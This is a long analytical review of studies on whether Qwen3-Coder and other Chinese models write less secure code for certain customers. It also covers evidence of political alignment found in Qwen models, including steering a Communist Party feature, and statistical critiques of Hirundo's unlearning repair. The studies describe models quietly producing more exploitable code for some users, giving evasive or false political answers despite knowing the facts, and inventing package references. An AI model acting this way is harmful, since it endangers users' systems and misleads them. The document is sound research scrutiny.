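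No reading makes the text and the chart agree for all four models. The chart may average the Chinese and Russian versions, in which case a model that refused every Chinese version and no Russian one would score about 55%, close to Qwen3-Coder's rate. But MiniMax's 80% would then mean it also refused many of the Russian tasks, and DeepSeek's rate would still be far too low.

The pairs are also incomplete. The appendix describes 20 prompts with two versions each, but the list contains only 20 prompts in total, 11 about China and nine about Russia. The two China prompts without a Russian counterpart ask for a secure messaging app for Uyghurs abroad and an app for Chinese whistleblowers. Booz Allen used a whistleblower platform of this kind as the example for its refusal chart, although the list has no Russian version to compare it with.

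The models' written reasoning, where available, is more informative than the averages. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to build a web app for Falun Gong on the grounds that China has banned the movement. MiniMax's reasoning on a missile-related task cites a rule against "assistance with military or warfare activities", which doesn't mention China. MiniMax wrote the code anyway, with references to six software packages that don't exist. Such a rule could explain some of MiniMax's refusals without any political motive, so the Russian versions matter most for this model, and Booz Allen should publish the refusal rates for those versions separately.

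Booz Allen could capture only part of Qwen3-Coder's reasoning. In the clearest example, given a prompt in Chinese for an FBI tip line, the model described Falun Gong as an illegal organization and a cult. This suggests that political material can surface in Qwen3-Coder's answers to programming requests, but it doesn't show whether the programs themselves are less secure.

### The Los Alamos shuffling test

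In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's code varies with the persona it is given, and how much of that variation is chance. Most of the team works at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. They gave each model a persona with one of 20 gender labels, 112 countries or 234 occupations, then set it ordinary programming exercises unrelated to that persona. They collected 30.73 million short programs from seven models, made by Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI.

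They measured whether a program passed its tests and how closely it resembled a reference solution. The second measure, CodeBLEU, compares wording, structure and data flow. It detects changes in how a model writes code, but a higher score doesn't mean better code.

Suppose programs written under a Brazilian persona average 40 points on CodeBLEU and those written under a Norwegian one average 43. The researchers used a shuffling test to judge whether a difference like this was due to the country or to chance.

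Some exercises are harder than others, so they first subtracted each exercise's average from the scores of the programs written for it. Next they calculated an average for each country and measured how widely the 112 averages were spread. Then they randomly shuffled the scores among the personas within each exercise. This breaks any real connection between country and code, but keeps the exercises, the scores and the size of each country's sample the same.

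They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and measured the spread after each shuffle, which shows how large the spread usually is when the labels mean nothing. Then they divided the spread under the real labels by the typical shuffled spread. A ratio of 1 means the real countries differ no more than randomly assigned labels do, and a ratio of 2 means they differ twice as much.

In 12 of the 14 combinations of seven models and two sets of exercises, the raw CodeBLEU averages varied more by country than by gender or occupation. But each country had fewer programs than each gender or occupation, and small samples produce more scattered averages. The shuffling test accounted for this and reversed the ranking. The median ratio for country was 1.00, and country had a significant effect on CodeBLEU in just two combinations.

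Occupation had a median ratio of 1.29 and was significant in 10 of the 14, but the excess spread was only 0.141 CodeBLEU points, and the occupations with the highest pass rates differed from model to model. Eren and colleagues also could not separate the effect of gender from that of wording. When they regrouped the programs by the noun in the persona, ignoring gender, they found almost as many significant differences. Hirundo's experiment has the same problem because it used a single phrase for each named customer.

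The audit doesn't refute Hirundo or Booz Allen. It included neither Qwen3-Coder nor any other Chinese model, it didn't measure security, and its personas described the model itself, not a customer. Because the test measures the spread across all 112 countries, it could easily miss special treatment of one of them. If one country's average differed from the rest by three times the typical chance deviation, the ratio would rise only from 1.00 to about 1.04.

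The method is the more useful part for the question about Qwen. CrowdStrike could shuffle its 121 customer labels within each of its 50 tasks and test whether the real labels produce more variation than the shuffled ones. Hirundo could do the same if it added a few dozen ordinary customers to its experiment.

### Security warnings across 18 personas

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, did measure security. Their prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B described the developer asking for help by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (man, woman or non-binary) and experience (one or seven years), making 18 personas. A neutral prompt left out the description. The tasks were 1,055 puzzles from programming competitions.

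The researchers tried five ways of presenting the persona and chose the one that most reliably led the models to mention it, which made any effect easier to find. They found, for example, that Gemini often greeted the developer in a local language and wrote code that was harder to maintain for junior developers.

They found no systematic pattern in security. They checked the programs with Bandit, which scans Python code for common weaknesses. It raised 40 warnings in about 20,000 programs from Gemini, all of low severity and scattered across the personas. In 16,117 programs from GPT-OSS-120B it raised 916 warnings, between 34 and 71 per persona, compared with 48 for the neutral prompt. The highest count, 71, is slightly more than chance would normally produce if the warnings were independent. But one program can set off several warnings, so a single repeated coding practice could account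 for it.

This is weaker evidence against a security gap than it may seem, because competition puzzles are typically calculations with no accounts, passwords or database, which leaves little to attack. The study also did not test political customers or Qwen3-Coder.

Another of its results shows how missing runs can mislead. GPT-OSS-120B appeared more accurate with every persona than with the neutral prompt, by 4.5 percentage points on average. But the model failed to finish 275 answers for the neutral prompt and about 203 for each persona, and the published rates match a calculation that counts unfinished answers as wrong. Among finished answers, accuracy was about 50% for the neutral prompt and 51% for the personas, so most of the apparent benefit disappears. About a fifth of the answers were missing in this experiment. In Booz Allen's study, more than two-thirds of the runs went unscored,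 and the company hasn't published how the unscored runs were distributed among the customers.

### AI judges, scanners and live attacks

Some of the differences between these studies come from how the researchers decided which programs were insecure.

Scanners are fast and consistent, but they are not good at detecting missing code. The main flaw in Hirundo's apps is a missing ownership check, and every line the model wrote may look harmless. *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that Hirundo ran the scanner Semgrep on 1,840 apps with a set of security rules from Meta. Semgrep flagged two apps, while live attacks broke into 1,144.

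Antipov notes that this result applies to one set of rules, not to Semgrep in general. Still, Hirundo would have found no gap if it had relied on that scanner alone. Bandit is a similar kind of tool, so the low number of warnings in the persona study can't rule out flaws of this type.

A language model used as a judge can read the whole program and detect a missing check, but it also makes mistakes. CrowdStrike's judge rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To test it, a human analyst rated 85 randomly chosen programs on the same scale. For 91% of them, the judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable.

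If the judge's 9% error rate is the same for all customers, it only makes the 8-point gap look smaller than it is. A true difference of 10 points would appear as about 8. The larger risk is that the judge is stricter with some customers than with others. A program for a control system in Tibet may contain the customer's name or comments about critical infrastructure, which may lead the judge to rate the same flaw more harshly. With 85 programs for 121 settings, CrowdStrike couldn't have detected this. A simple check would be to change only the name in a finished program and have the judge rate both versions.

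Booz Allen combined an AI reviewer with static analysis and pattern matching. This should catch more flaws than any one method, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Booz Allen reports that standard scanners missed many of the flaws, so the AI reviewer probably found a large share of them. CrowdStrike published a comparison of its judge with human experts, but Booz Allen hasn't published one for its reviewer.

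Hirundo tested the code with live attacks. An exploit either gets the data or doesn't, whatever the customer's name is, so a biased judge can't skew the result. Hirundo's individual measurements are therefore more trustworthy than those of CrowdStrike or Booz Allen, although it tested only one task.

### Where the studies agree and clash

The most important agreement is that Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code for a customer connected with the US government, even though they used different tasks and scoring methods. Booz Allen had reported its result in June, which strengthens Hirundo's case because Hirundo had a specific prediction to test and couldn't choose the direction of the effect after seeing its data. But Booz Allen doesn't say which size of Qwen3-Coder it used, so the two companies may have tested different models.

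Booz Allen's and Hirundo's results agree less well about Hong Kong. Booz Allen found that topics such as the Hong Kong democracy movement led to the strongest refusals, and it names Qwen3 as one of the models that refused. Hirundo used the same description of the customer, "a Hong Kong democracy advocacy group", and reports 190 apps for it, as many as for each contractor. Perhaps the smaller model refuses less often, or Hirundo repeated the request until it had enough apps. If the model refused any requests, Hirundo should publish how many.

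CrowdStrike's study supports the idea that political references can affect a Chinese model's code, but not the claim about Americans. Its settings included several US companies and the phrase "based in the USA", but its examples of significantly worse code involve Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all subjects of political control within China. R1 may have treated US customers normally, or CrowdStrike may not have reported those results.

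The Chinese models also behave differently from one another. Kimi's score didn't change for the US agency, although its reasoning cites Chinese law when it refuses other requests. A model can evidently have strong political restrictions without writing worse code for Americans. Claude's score changed in the customer's favor, so sensitivity to the customer's name isn't limited to Chinese models.

Antipov wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions. This can be true even though there has been no third-party replication, if the check was a critical reading of Hirundo's data and not a new experiment.

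The two academic studies don't contradict the three companies' findings, because they used other models, other tasks and mostly apolitical personas. But they make it harder to assume that naming just any country will noticeably change a model's code. Both studies included GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight US model. Repeating Hirundo's five prompts and live attacks with it would show whether its code also becomes easier to attack when the customer is an American defense contractor.

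## Evidence that Qwen models carry a political alignment

Hirundo attributes the security gap to Qwen3-Coder's political alignment, which is possible only if the model has one. Several groups have asked Qwen models political questions and graded the answers, and two researchers have searched the internal activity of a small Qwen model for political patterns. Most of this evidence concerns models other than Qwen3-Coder, but it supports the premise.

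### Political questions for Chinese models

Qwen models were censored before Qwen3-Coder was released. In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Willison (June 2024) described how Leonard Lin spent a weekend questioning Qwen 2. The model's answers seemed to depend heavily on how he worded the prompt.

SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the general Qwen3 models, which belong to the same generation as Qwen3-Coder, in May 2025. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that SpeechMap found broad censorship on topics critical of China. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish. SpeechMap also got many error messages from Qwen-Max, a commercial model that Alibaba runs as an online service, and took them as a sign of an extra filter on that service. The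 open models have no such filter when people run them on their own machines.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published a more systematic comparison in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors, though the error rates overlapped. Euronews (2026) reported error rates of 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, 22% for DeepSeek, and at most 10% for the non-Chinese models. Some of the errors were omissions. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, answered that the authorities "manage the internet in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign sites.

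All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between the two languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. This counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that Chinese models merely repeat text from the Chinese web, because asking in English should then remove most of the difference between the models. Pan and Xu warn that they only compared different models at one point in time, without an experiment, so they can't determine the cause.

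*State censorship shapes how Chinese chatbots respond to sensitive political topics* tested the Chinese models BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, but not Qwen. The company Interpretic later put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and its AI judge marked 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects as censored.

In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* brought Qwen's censorship to a general audience. CBS reported that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. This example is especially relevant because one of Hirundo's named customers is a Hong Kong democracy group.

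China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes the Qwen3 models as trained to give positive information about nearly anything to do with China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that, of three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek refused most often, while Qwen and Baidu's Ernie gave longer answers that were sometimes embellished or misleading. Counting only refusals would therefore make Qwen look more open than it is.

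Ignorance alone doesn't explain the misleading answers either. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that Qwen3-32B answers sensitive questions sometimes correctly and sometimes falsely, which it could hardly do if it had never learned the facts. The paper's error rates aren't typical, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that produced many falsehoods.

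### Hirundo's 500 questions

Hirundo built its own test, CCPC-500, which has 500 questions on politically sensitive topics. Luria reports that 449 of the answers (89.8%) from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, were censored or aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. For Qwen3-Coder, the model in the code experiment, the figure was 233 (46.6%).

Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, reported that "a specific Alibaba Qwen model" showed censorship or bias in nearly nine in ten responses, including a denial that Uyghur forced labor camps exist and evasive answers about Tiananmen Square. That figure matches the general model's score, and Qwen3-Coder's rate is about half as high. The two models are easy to mix up because Mills went straight from this finding to Qwen3-Coder's security gap.

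Size can't easily explain the difference, since the general model is only slightly larger than the coder. But the two models also differ in generation and purpose. Alibaba may have given the coder less political training, its extra training on code may have weakened the effect, or the newer generation may be more restricted. Running CCPC-500 on the general Qwen3 model of the coder's size would help separate these explanations, because that model is from the same generation as the coder but isn't specialized for code.

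A rate of 46.6% is still substantial. Hirundo's modified versions of both models score below 5%, so its judge doesn't mark every answer on these subjects as biased. Ordinary American and European models would be a better baseline, because Hirundo modified its versions to remove this behavior. Booz Allen's refusal tests also suggest that the coder's alignment is real.

### Why the rates differ so much

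The German company Aleph Alpha published another large test in September 2026, covering 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

| Questions | Model | What counted | Share of answers |
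|---|---|---|---|
| CCPC-500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Censorship or alignment with the Party | 89.8% |
| CCPC-500 | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Censorship, bias or propaganda | 46.6% |
| Pan and Xu's sensitive questions, in Chinese | Qwen3.8-27B | Censorship | 86.7% |
| Aleph Alpha's 967 topics | Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | Any answer that wasn't balanced | 59% to 83% |

These percentages depend first of all on the questions asked, so they don't measure how censored a model is in general. Interpretic's 86.7% covers only the 113 sensitive questions in Pan and Xu's set of 145. If Interpretic had counted the other 32 and found no censorship in them, the figure would have been 68%.

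The language of the prompt also affects the answers, though test results differ on how much. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to 25 or more models for the testing company Vals AI. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports nearly identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, from just over 100 prompts. One possible reason is that it covers chatbots, where a filter in the online service can block a subject in every language. A test that sorts answers into a few broad types will also miss differences in tone that a finer scale would detect.

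The definition of censorship can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Ozerov scores each answer from −1, for the least pro-China, to +1, for the most, and lets readers choose how to treat refusals. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gives 30 answers that score +1 and 20 that score −1. Its average is 0.10 if refusals count as 0, 0.20 if they are left out, and 0.60 if they count as pro-China. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. Qwen3.8 Max ranks second in his main chart of pro-China lean, behind DeepSeek R1.

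Most of these tests also use a language model to grade the answers, and that model has its own biases. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* found the least bias in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but the grading model was closely related to it, so the author used a model from the French company Mistral as a second reference point. Qwen3-32B also scored far below the Chinese model MiniMax M2.7, so Chinese models differ widely.

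Even with a different judge, nobody has a neutral standard to grade against. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean includes describing the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", and a Chinese official would set the neutral point elsewhere. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) suggests measuring how far a model departs from other companies' models, which shows whether it is unusual without deciding which answers are right. For each question, a judge rates every model's answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. The researchers subtract the other models' median rating from the audited model's rating, then take the median of these differences over all questions. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, but the method would work equally well for Qwen3-Coder.

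Another solution is to pair requests about China with similar ones about something else, as Booz Allen did. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts making political claims. The Chinese models, except Z.ai's GLM 5.2, were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts with well-founded criticism of China than posts with comparable harmless claims. A general tendency to avoid writing about politics can't explain a difference that large.

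Leybovich used 496 such pairs to test 17 decision models built on newer Qwen models. All but one rated the request about China as more in need of restriction, by 10 to 23 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was −0.2 points for a comparable OpenAI model and 5.1 points for Google's. Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the companies that adapted it. The results only partly support him. Two of the models share the same two-billion-parameter Qwen base but have gaps of 1.3 and 11.0 points, so the adapting company's training can evidently remove most of the bias.

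### Political features inside a Qwen model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) studied what happens inside a model before it writes, which question tests cannot show. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two general models of about eight billion parameters each. Bricken works at the AI company Anthropic, and Jiralerspong did the work as a fellow there.

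As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers rarely mean anything recognizable, but certain combinations tend to appear whenever the text involves a particular subject or the model is about to respond in a particular way. Researchers call such a combination a feature. For example, one feature might be strong in passages about cooking, and another just before the model refuses a request.

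A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that learns a list of features for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken gave both models the same text, half from web pages and half from chats, and recorded 100 million matching pairs of activations from their middle layers. They trained the crosscoder to rebuild each model's activations from a list of 131,072 features, using only about 200 at a time. Because the crosscoder could use so few, each feature had to capture something common enough to be worth including.

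An ordinary crosscoder is not very good at finding differences between models. During training it earns more from a feature that helps to rebuild both sets of activations than from one that helps with only one of them, so it favors what the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with this by dividing the list into three parts: features only for Qwen, features only for Llama, and shared features. Training then minimizes the combined error:

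error = |Qwen's activations − (Qwen-only + shared features)|² + |Llama's activations − (Llama-only + shared features)|²

The Qwen-only features can't reduce the error for Llama, so training doesn't push them to become shared. In the main version, the researchers set aside 5% of the list for exclusive features.

Another language model then wrote a short description of each feature, based on the passages where the feature was strongest. The researchers picked out features whose descriptions looked worrying and tested them further. They stress that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Earlier research had also led them to expect political features, so the search wasn't entirely open-ended.

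The Qwen-only features included a broad one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for China's claim to Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status, and the argument over whether Chinese loans trap poor countries in debt. The Llama-only features included one for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely good or superior.

### Turning a feature up or down

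A feature that appears alongside propaganda might only track the subject, without affecting what the model writes. To find out, the researchers changed the features directly, which is known as steering:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature

A positive strength turns the feature up, and a negative one turns it down. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

Without steering, Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When Jiralerspong and Bricken turned the Party feature up, the model produced something close to propaganda, and when they turned it down, the answer was more truthful. They repeated this on 30 prompts at several steering strengths, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. Agreement with the Party's positions rose and fell with the steering strength, while the text remained coherent. The feature had almost no effect when they translated it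 into Llama's activations.

The result for Tiananmen Square suggests that refusal and propaganda are closely connected in this model. A single adjustment replaced a refusal with facts when applied in one direction and with the official version when applied in the other. The result is also consistent with the finding that Qwen models contain facts that they often leave out of their answers.

Turning up the Llama feature had much the same effect, changing a balanced answer into a strong claim of American superiority. Turning it down had no clear effect. Chinese models are therefore not the only ones with an internal national slant, although in this example Llama gave a balanced answer by default, while Qwen refused to answer.

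The Party feature is also the more robust of the two. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder five times, varying the starting point and the share of exclusive features. They found the Party feature every time, the American one in four runs, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. They also found a Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but this is only partly independent confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

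"Exclusive" here means only that no single combination of Llama's activations corresponds to Qwen's feature. Llama can still describe the Party's positions well. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Alibaba may have trained the model to answer this way, or the model may have picked up the tendency from its training text.

### Political answers and insecure code

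The steering experiment is the best evidence that a political alignment can exist in a Qwen model's weights and control its answers. It doesn't show this for Qwen3-Coder, a different model trained more heavily on code. None of the question tests or steering experiments measured whether a program was secure.

The evidence also fits Hirundo's Hong Kong democracy group better than its American defense contractor. The questions concern subjects that the Chinese government restricts, such as Tiananmen Square, the Uyghurs and Hong Kong, and Qwen3-8B has a feature for Hong Kong's status. This kind of alignment might become active when the customer is a Hong Kong democracy group. An American defense contractor is not a restricted subject, and a model can repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan without treating Americans any worse. Explaining the gap between the two contractors would require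 a broader political alignment than these tests have measured.

Some of Ozerov's tests did come closer to everyday work. In a few routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's latest image generator, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, so a political slant can appear in work that isn't about politics. He also changed the system prompt to say that the model was working inside a company in a particular country, which resembles Hirundo's method. Naming the United States generally made the answers less favorable to China. The models seem to have adapted to their presumed audience, which doesn't suggest that they would serve an American company badly. Chinese models also typically leaned less toward China when Ozerov ran them inside the software that turns them into coding agents.

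Jiralerspong and Bricken's method could test Hirundo's explanation more directly. Researchers could look for a Party feature in Qwen3-Coder and check how strongly each of Hirundo's five prompts activates it. They could then strengthen and weaken the feature while the model writes the secret-storage app for the same customer, and count how many of the apps the attacks break into. If the feature activated for the Hong Kong group but not for the US contractor, the two gaps would probably have different causes.

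## What happens when the political alignment is removed

Schneier asked for more details on how Hirundo removed the bias, which is the part of the study that bears on its cause. Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder to change its political answers, then had the altered model write the same apps for the same customers. This tests whether the political alignment causes the bias, but only if the original model showed the bias reliably and the alteration changed nothing else in the model.

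### What Hirundo has disclosed

In his comment under Schneier's post, Luria said that Hirundo's technology finds and reduces such problems in a model's weights. He referred readers to an earlier company post on what "westernizing" Qwen means. He also said that Hirundo worked only on the model's geopolitical bias and didn't unlearn any coding tasks, a detail that is important for interpreting the results.

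If Luria's description is accurate, Hirundo changed how the model handles politics, and the code changed as a side effect. That is a much more interesting result than training the model on secure code written for American contractors would have produced. Such training would have been the easiest way to close the security gap, but it would have revealed nothing about the cause.

Luria calls the method "behavioral unlearning" in the study. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes this as extra training that makes a model forget one behavior while keeping its other abilities. Many procedures fit that description. A commenter signing as "C.T." guessed that Hirundo used a polished form of abliteration, a technique that finds the direction in a model's weights associated with refusing and subtracts it. C.T. also found few details on the company's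 website. Abliteration alone would probably not have been enough for Hirundo's purpose, because Qwen models often give the official version of events instead of refusing.

To judge the experiment properly, readers would want to know what examples Hirundo used and whether any mentioned contractors, companies or Hong Kong organizations. Neither is clear from the term "behavioral unlearning". Because both models are public, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly how much each weight changed and which layers Hirundo altered most. This comparison won't show which examples produced the change.

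### How unlearning changes the weights

In ordinary training, a program takes an example of a good answer and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the probability of that answer. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that answer more likely and goes on to the next example. Unlearning uses the same method to make some kind of answer less likely.

Developers usually balance two goals. They want the unwanted behavior to disappear, and they want the model to stay as it was in every other respect. In simplified form, the training tries to minimize:

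total error = unwanted behavior that remains + λ × change in other behavior

The developer chooses the number λ. Training removes the behavior thoroughly when λ is low but may damage other abilities. Raising λ protects those abilities but may leave some of the behavior in place.

For a question about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, training might make an evasive answer less likely and a factual one more likely. It would also compare the model's answers about cooking or Python with the original model's answers, and correct any drift.

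Side effects are hard to avoid because the same weights contribute to answers about Hong Kong and to code for login pages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) evaluated unlearning as a way to make language models safer, and the title of their paper, *The gains do not make up for the losses*, is a fair warning about the downsides. The old behavior may also survive in a weaker form that an unfamiliar prompt can bring out.

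Side effects of unlearning can both support and weaken Hirundo's argument. The company wants to show that political training affects code, so its argument depends on unlearning changing the code too. But if unlearning can change code through weights that code and politics share, it can also change code for reasons unrelated to politics.

### What changed in the altered model

The political part of the removal clearly worked, at least on Hirundo's own test, CCPC-500. The share of answers that the test's judge marked as censored, biased or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Hirundo had already got a similar result with the general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for which Luria reports a drop from 89.8% to 2.8%.

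The results for code are less clear-cut. None of the three security gaps was statistically significant in the altered model. On ten other programming tasks, the altered model produced working apps about as often as the original, and the share of exploitable apps was similar. This suggests that the alteration did little harm to the model's coding, but it also didn't make its code more secure in general, so customers who switch to it will still receive a lot of code that needs fixing.

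The ten tasks are probably the rest of the 11-task sample from which Hirundo chose its main task. If Hirundo also varied the customer's name in those ten, it should publish the gaps for both models, because they would show whether the effect and the repair extend beyond one app.

The appendix of *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the altered model still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral customer. This fits poorly with the headline that the model "closed all three gaps". Hirundo interprets this to mean that the effect now depends on the type of organization instead of the customer's country. If so, the altered model would treat a defense contractor differently from a football fan club, whatever the contractor's nationality.

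This repair is rather disappointing for a US defense contractor, which cares much more about how secure its own apps are than about whether a Chinese competitor's are equally bad. A gap between two customers can close because the worse-off one gets better code or because the better-off one gets worse code. In an invented example, the altered model might write exploitable apps 70% of the time for the US contractor and 69% for the Chinese one. The original gap of 11 points would have nearly disappeared without the American apps becoming any safer. Ruling this out requires comparing each customer's rate before and after the change, including the neutral customer's.

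The leftover gap might also be a fluke. The experiment allows about 14 comparisons between customers, and even if none of them reflected a real difference, there would be roughly a 50% chance of at least one statistically significant result. The same doubt applies equally to the three original gaps, which came from the same set of possible comparisons.

### What "in the weights" adds

Luria presents the experiment as the first proof that the vulnerability is in the model's weights. He writes that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen had found similar behavior but that neither "could show where the behavior lives".

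This claim is true but not very informative, since any such behavior in a model that runs without an outside filter must be in its weights. Showing this doesn't require an altered model. CrowdStrike had also run DeepSeek-R1's weights directly, so any real gap it found was in the weights too.

If the gap really got smaller, Hirundo's altered model is useful for testing a different claim, that political alignment causes the gap. If something else caused it, changing the model's answers about Tiananmen Square could easily have left the gap unchanged.

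### A lost gap may not be a smaller gap

The gap was statistically significant in the original model but not in the altered one. This alone does not show that the alteration reduced the gap, because a very small change can move a result across the threshold for significance.

With 190 apps per contractor, a gap has to be at least about 9.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. In the original model, the US contractor had 21 more exploitable apps than the Chinese one, a gap of 11 points. If the gap in the altered model had been 18 apps, or 9.5 points, Hirundo could have correctly written that it was no longer significant, even though it had shrunk by only three apps.

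The right test compares the original model's gap with the altered model's. The calculation below, which is not Hirundo's, uses the published rates for the original model. For the altered model, it makes the most favorable assumption, that the gap was exactly zero, with 64.5% of the apps exploitable for both contractors.

The gap then fell by:

(0.7000 − 0.5895) − 0 = 0.1105

Four batches of 190 apps contribute to this figure, two from each model, and each adds some random error. The standard error of the change is:

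√(0.7000 × 0.3000/190 + 0.5895 × 0.4105/190 + 2 × 0.645 × 0.355/190) = 0.0692

Dividing the change by its standard error gives:

z = 0.1105 / 0.0692 = 1.60

The p-value is 0.11, meaning that if the alteration had no effect on the gap, a change at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from a widening of 2.5 points to a narrowing of nearly 25, so even if the gap disappeared completely, the alteration might have had no effect.

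The original gap had a z of 2.25 with the same number of apps per batch. The z for the change is lower because the change depends on two uncertain gaps instead of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an 11-point gap had completely disappeared, Hirundo would have needed nearly 600 apps per contractor from each model, about three times as many as it built.

The other two comparisons give almost the same result. If the Hong Kong group's gap and the gap with the security instruction had also fallen exactly to zero, each change would have a z of about 1.6. Together, the three changes would be fairly convincing, with a combined z of 2.8, which chance alone would produce about once in 200 experiments. But if each gap had only halved, none would be significant in the altered model, and Hirundo's statement would still be correct. The combined z for the change would then be 1.4, which is weak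 evidence.

#### Why the gap might shrink anyway

The way Hirundo chose its tests also complicates the comparison between the two models. It picked the task, and perhaps the three headline comparisons, because the original model showed clear gaps on them, so luck probably inflated those gaps. Even a second test of the unaltered original model would likely show smaller gaps.

The verdict on Hirundo's repair depends heavily on how much the original figures were inflated. Suppose the true gaps in the original model are half the size of the published ones. If Hirundo had rerun that model unchanged, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the three gaps came out significant, which would have made the model seem cured. If the published gaps are accurate, that chance is only about 5%.

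Hirundo could address this with little extra work by building a new batch of apps with both models at the same time and comparing only those. The comparison would then no longer be biased toward showing larger gaps in the original model.

### The control that is missing

Even if a larger experiment showed that the gap really did disappear, that wouldn't prove political alignment had caused the gap. Hirundo changed the model's weights, which can affect the code it writes in several ways.

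The gap may simply be fragile. Qwen3-Coder's response to "a US defense contractor" might depend partly on chance details of its exact weights, so any further training might change it, even training on unrelated text such as recipes.

The obvious control is another copy of Qwen3-Coder, altered by the same method and to the same extent but for an unrelated purpose, such as making it stop giving gardening advice. If this copy kept the security gap and the politically altered one lost it, the political content of the training would probably be responsible. If both lost the gap, Hirundo's explanation would be doubtful. Testing several copies of each kind would show how much of the change is specific to one run, since training on the same examples in a different order produces a somewhat different model.

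Even this control would leave another explanation possible. Training a model to answer evenly about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong may make its output less sensitive to countries in general. The gap between the contractors would then close because the word "Chinese" or "US" no longer had much effect on the code, whatever the reason for its earlier effect. Hirundo attributes the remaining gap to the type of organization rather than the country, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a political cause.

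Researchers could test whether the training removed only the political alignment or dulled the model's response to countries in general by using names that have no connection with Chinese politics. If the original model writes different code for a Brazilian and a Norwegian client, and the altered model doesn't, then the training has dulled that general response. Researchers could also strengthen the political alignment in steps, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with their Party feature. A gap that widened with each step would be much stronger evidence that the alignment causes it than a single comparison of before and after.

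### Other altered Qwen models

Hirundo is one of several companies that have changed the politics of a Qwen model. Interpretic released its own version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October. In November, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presented a version of the same model trained to reinforce what the company calls Western values. Hirundo followed on 29 November with patches for 17 decision models. Leybovich describes the patches as small updates to the Qwen part of each model.

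Decision models pick from a set of options, and restricting requests is only one of their uses. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a support message from a customer who has paid twice. The system has to decide which team should handle the message and how urgent it is.

| Altered model | Political measure | Before | After | Code security results |
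|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | Censored or biased answers to CCPC-500 | 46.6% | 4.0% | Three gaps no longer significant, one other gap left |
| Arete-27B | Propaganda in answers to 803 prompts | 22% | 0.9% | None reported |
| Interpretic's Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% | None reported |
| Hirundo's 17 decision models | Extra restriction of requests about China, on a 100-point scale | 1.3 to 23.1 points | 0.4 to 9.7 points | None, as they don't write apps |

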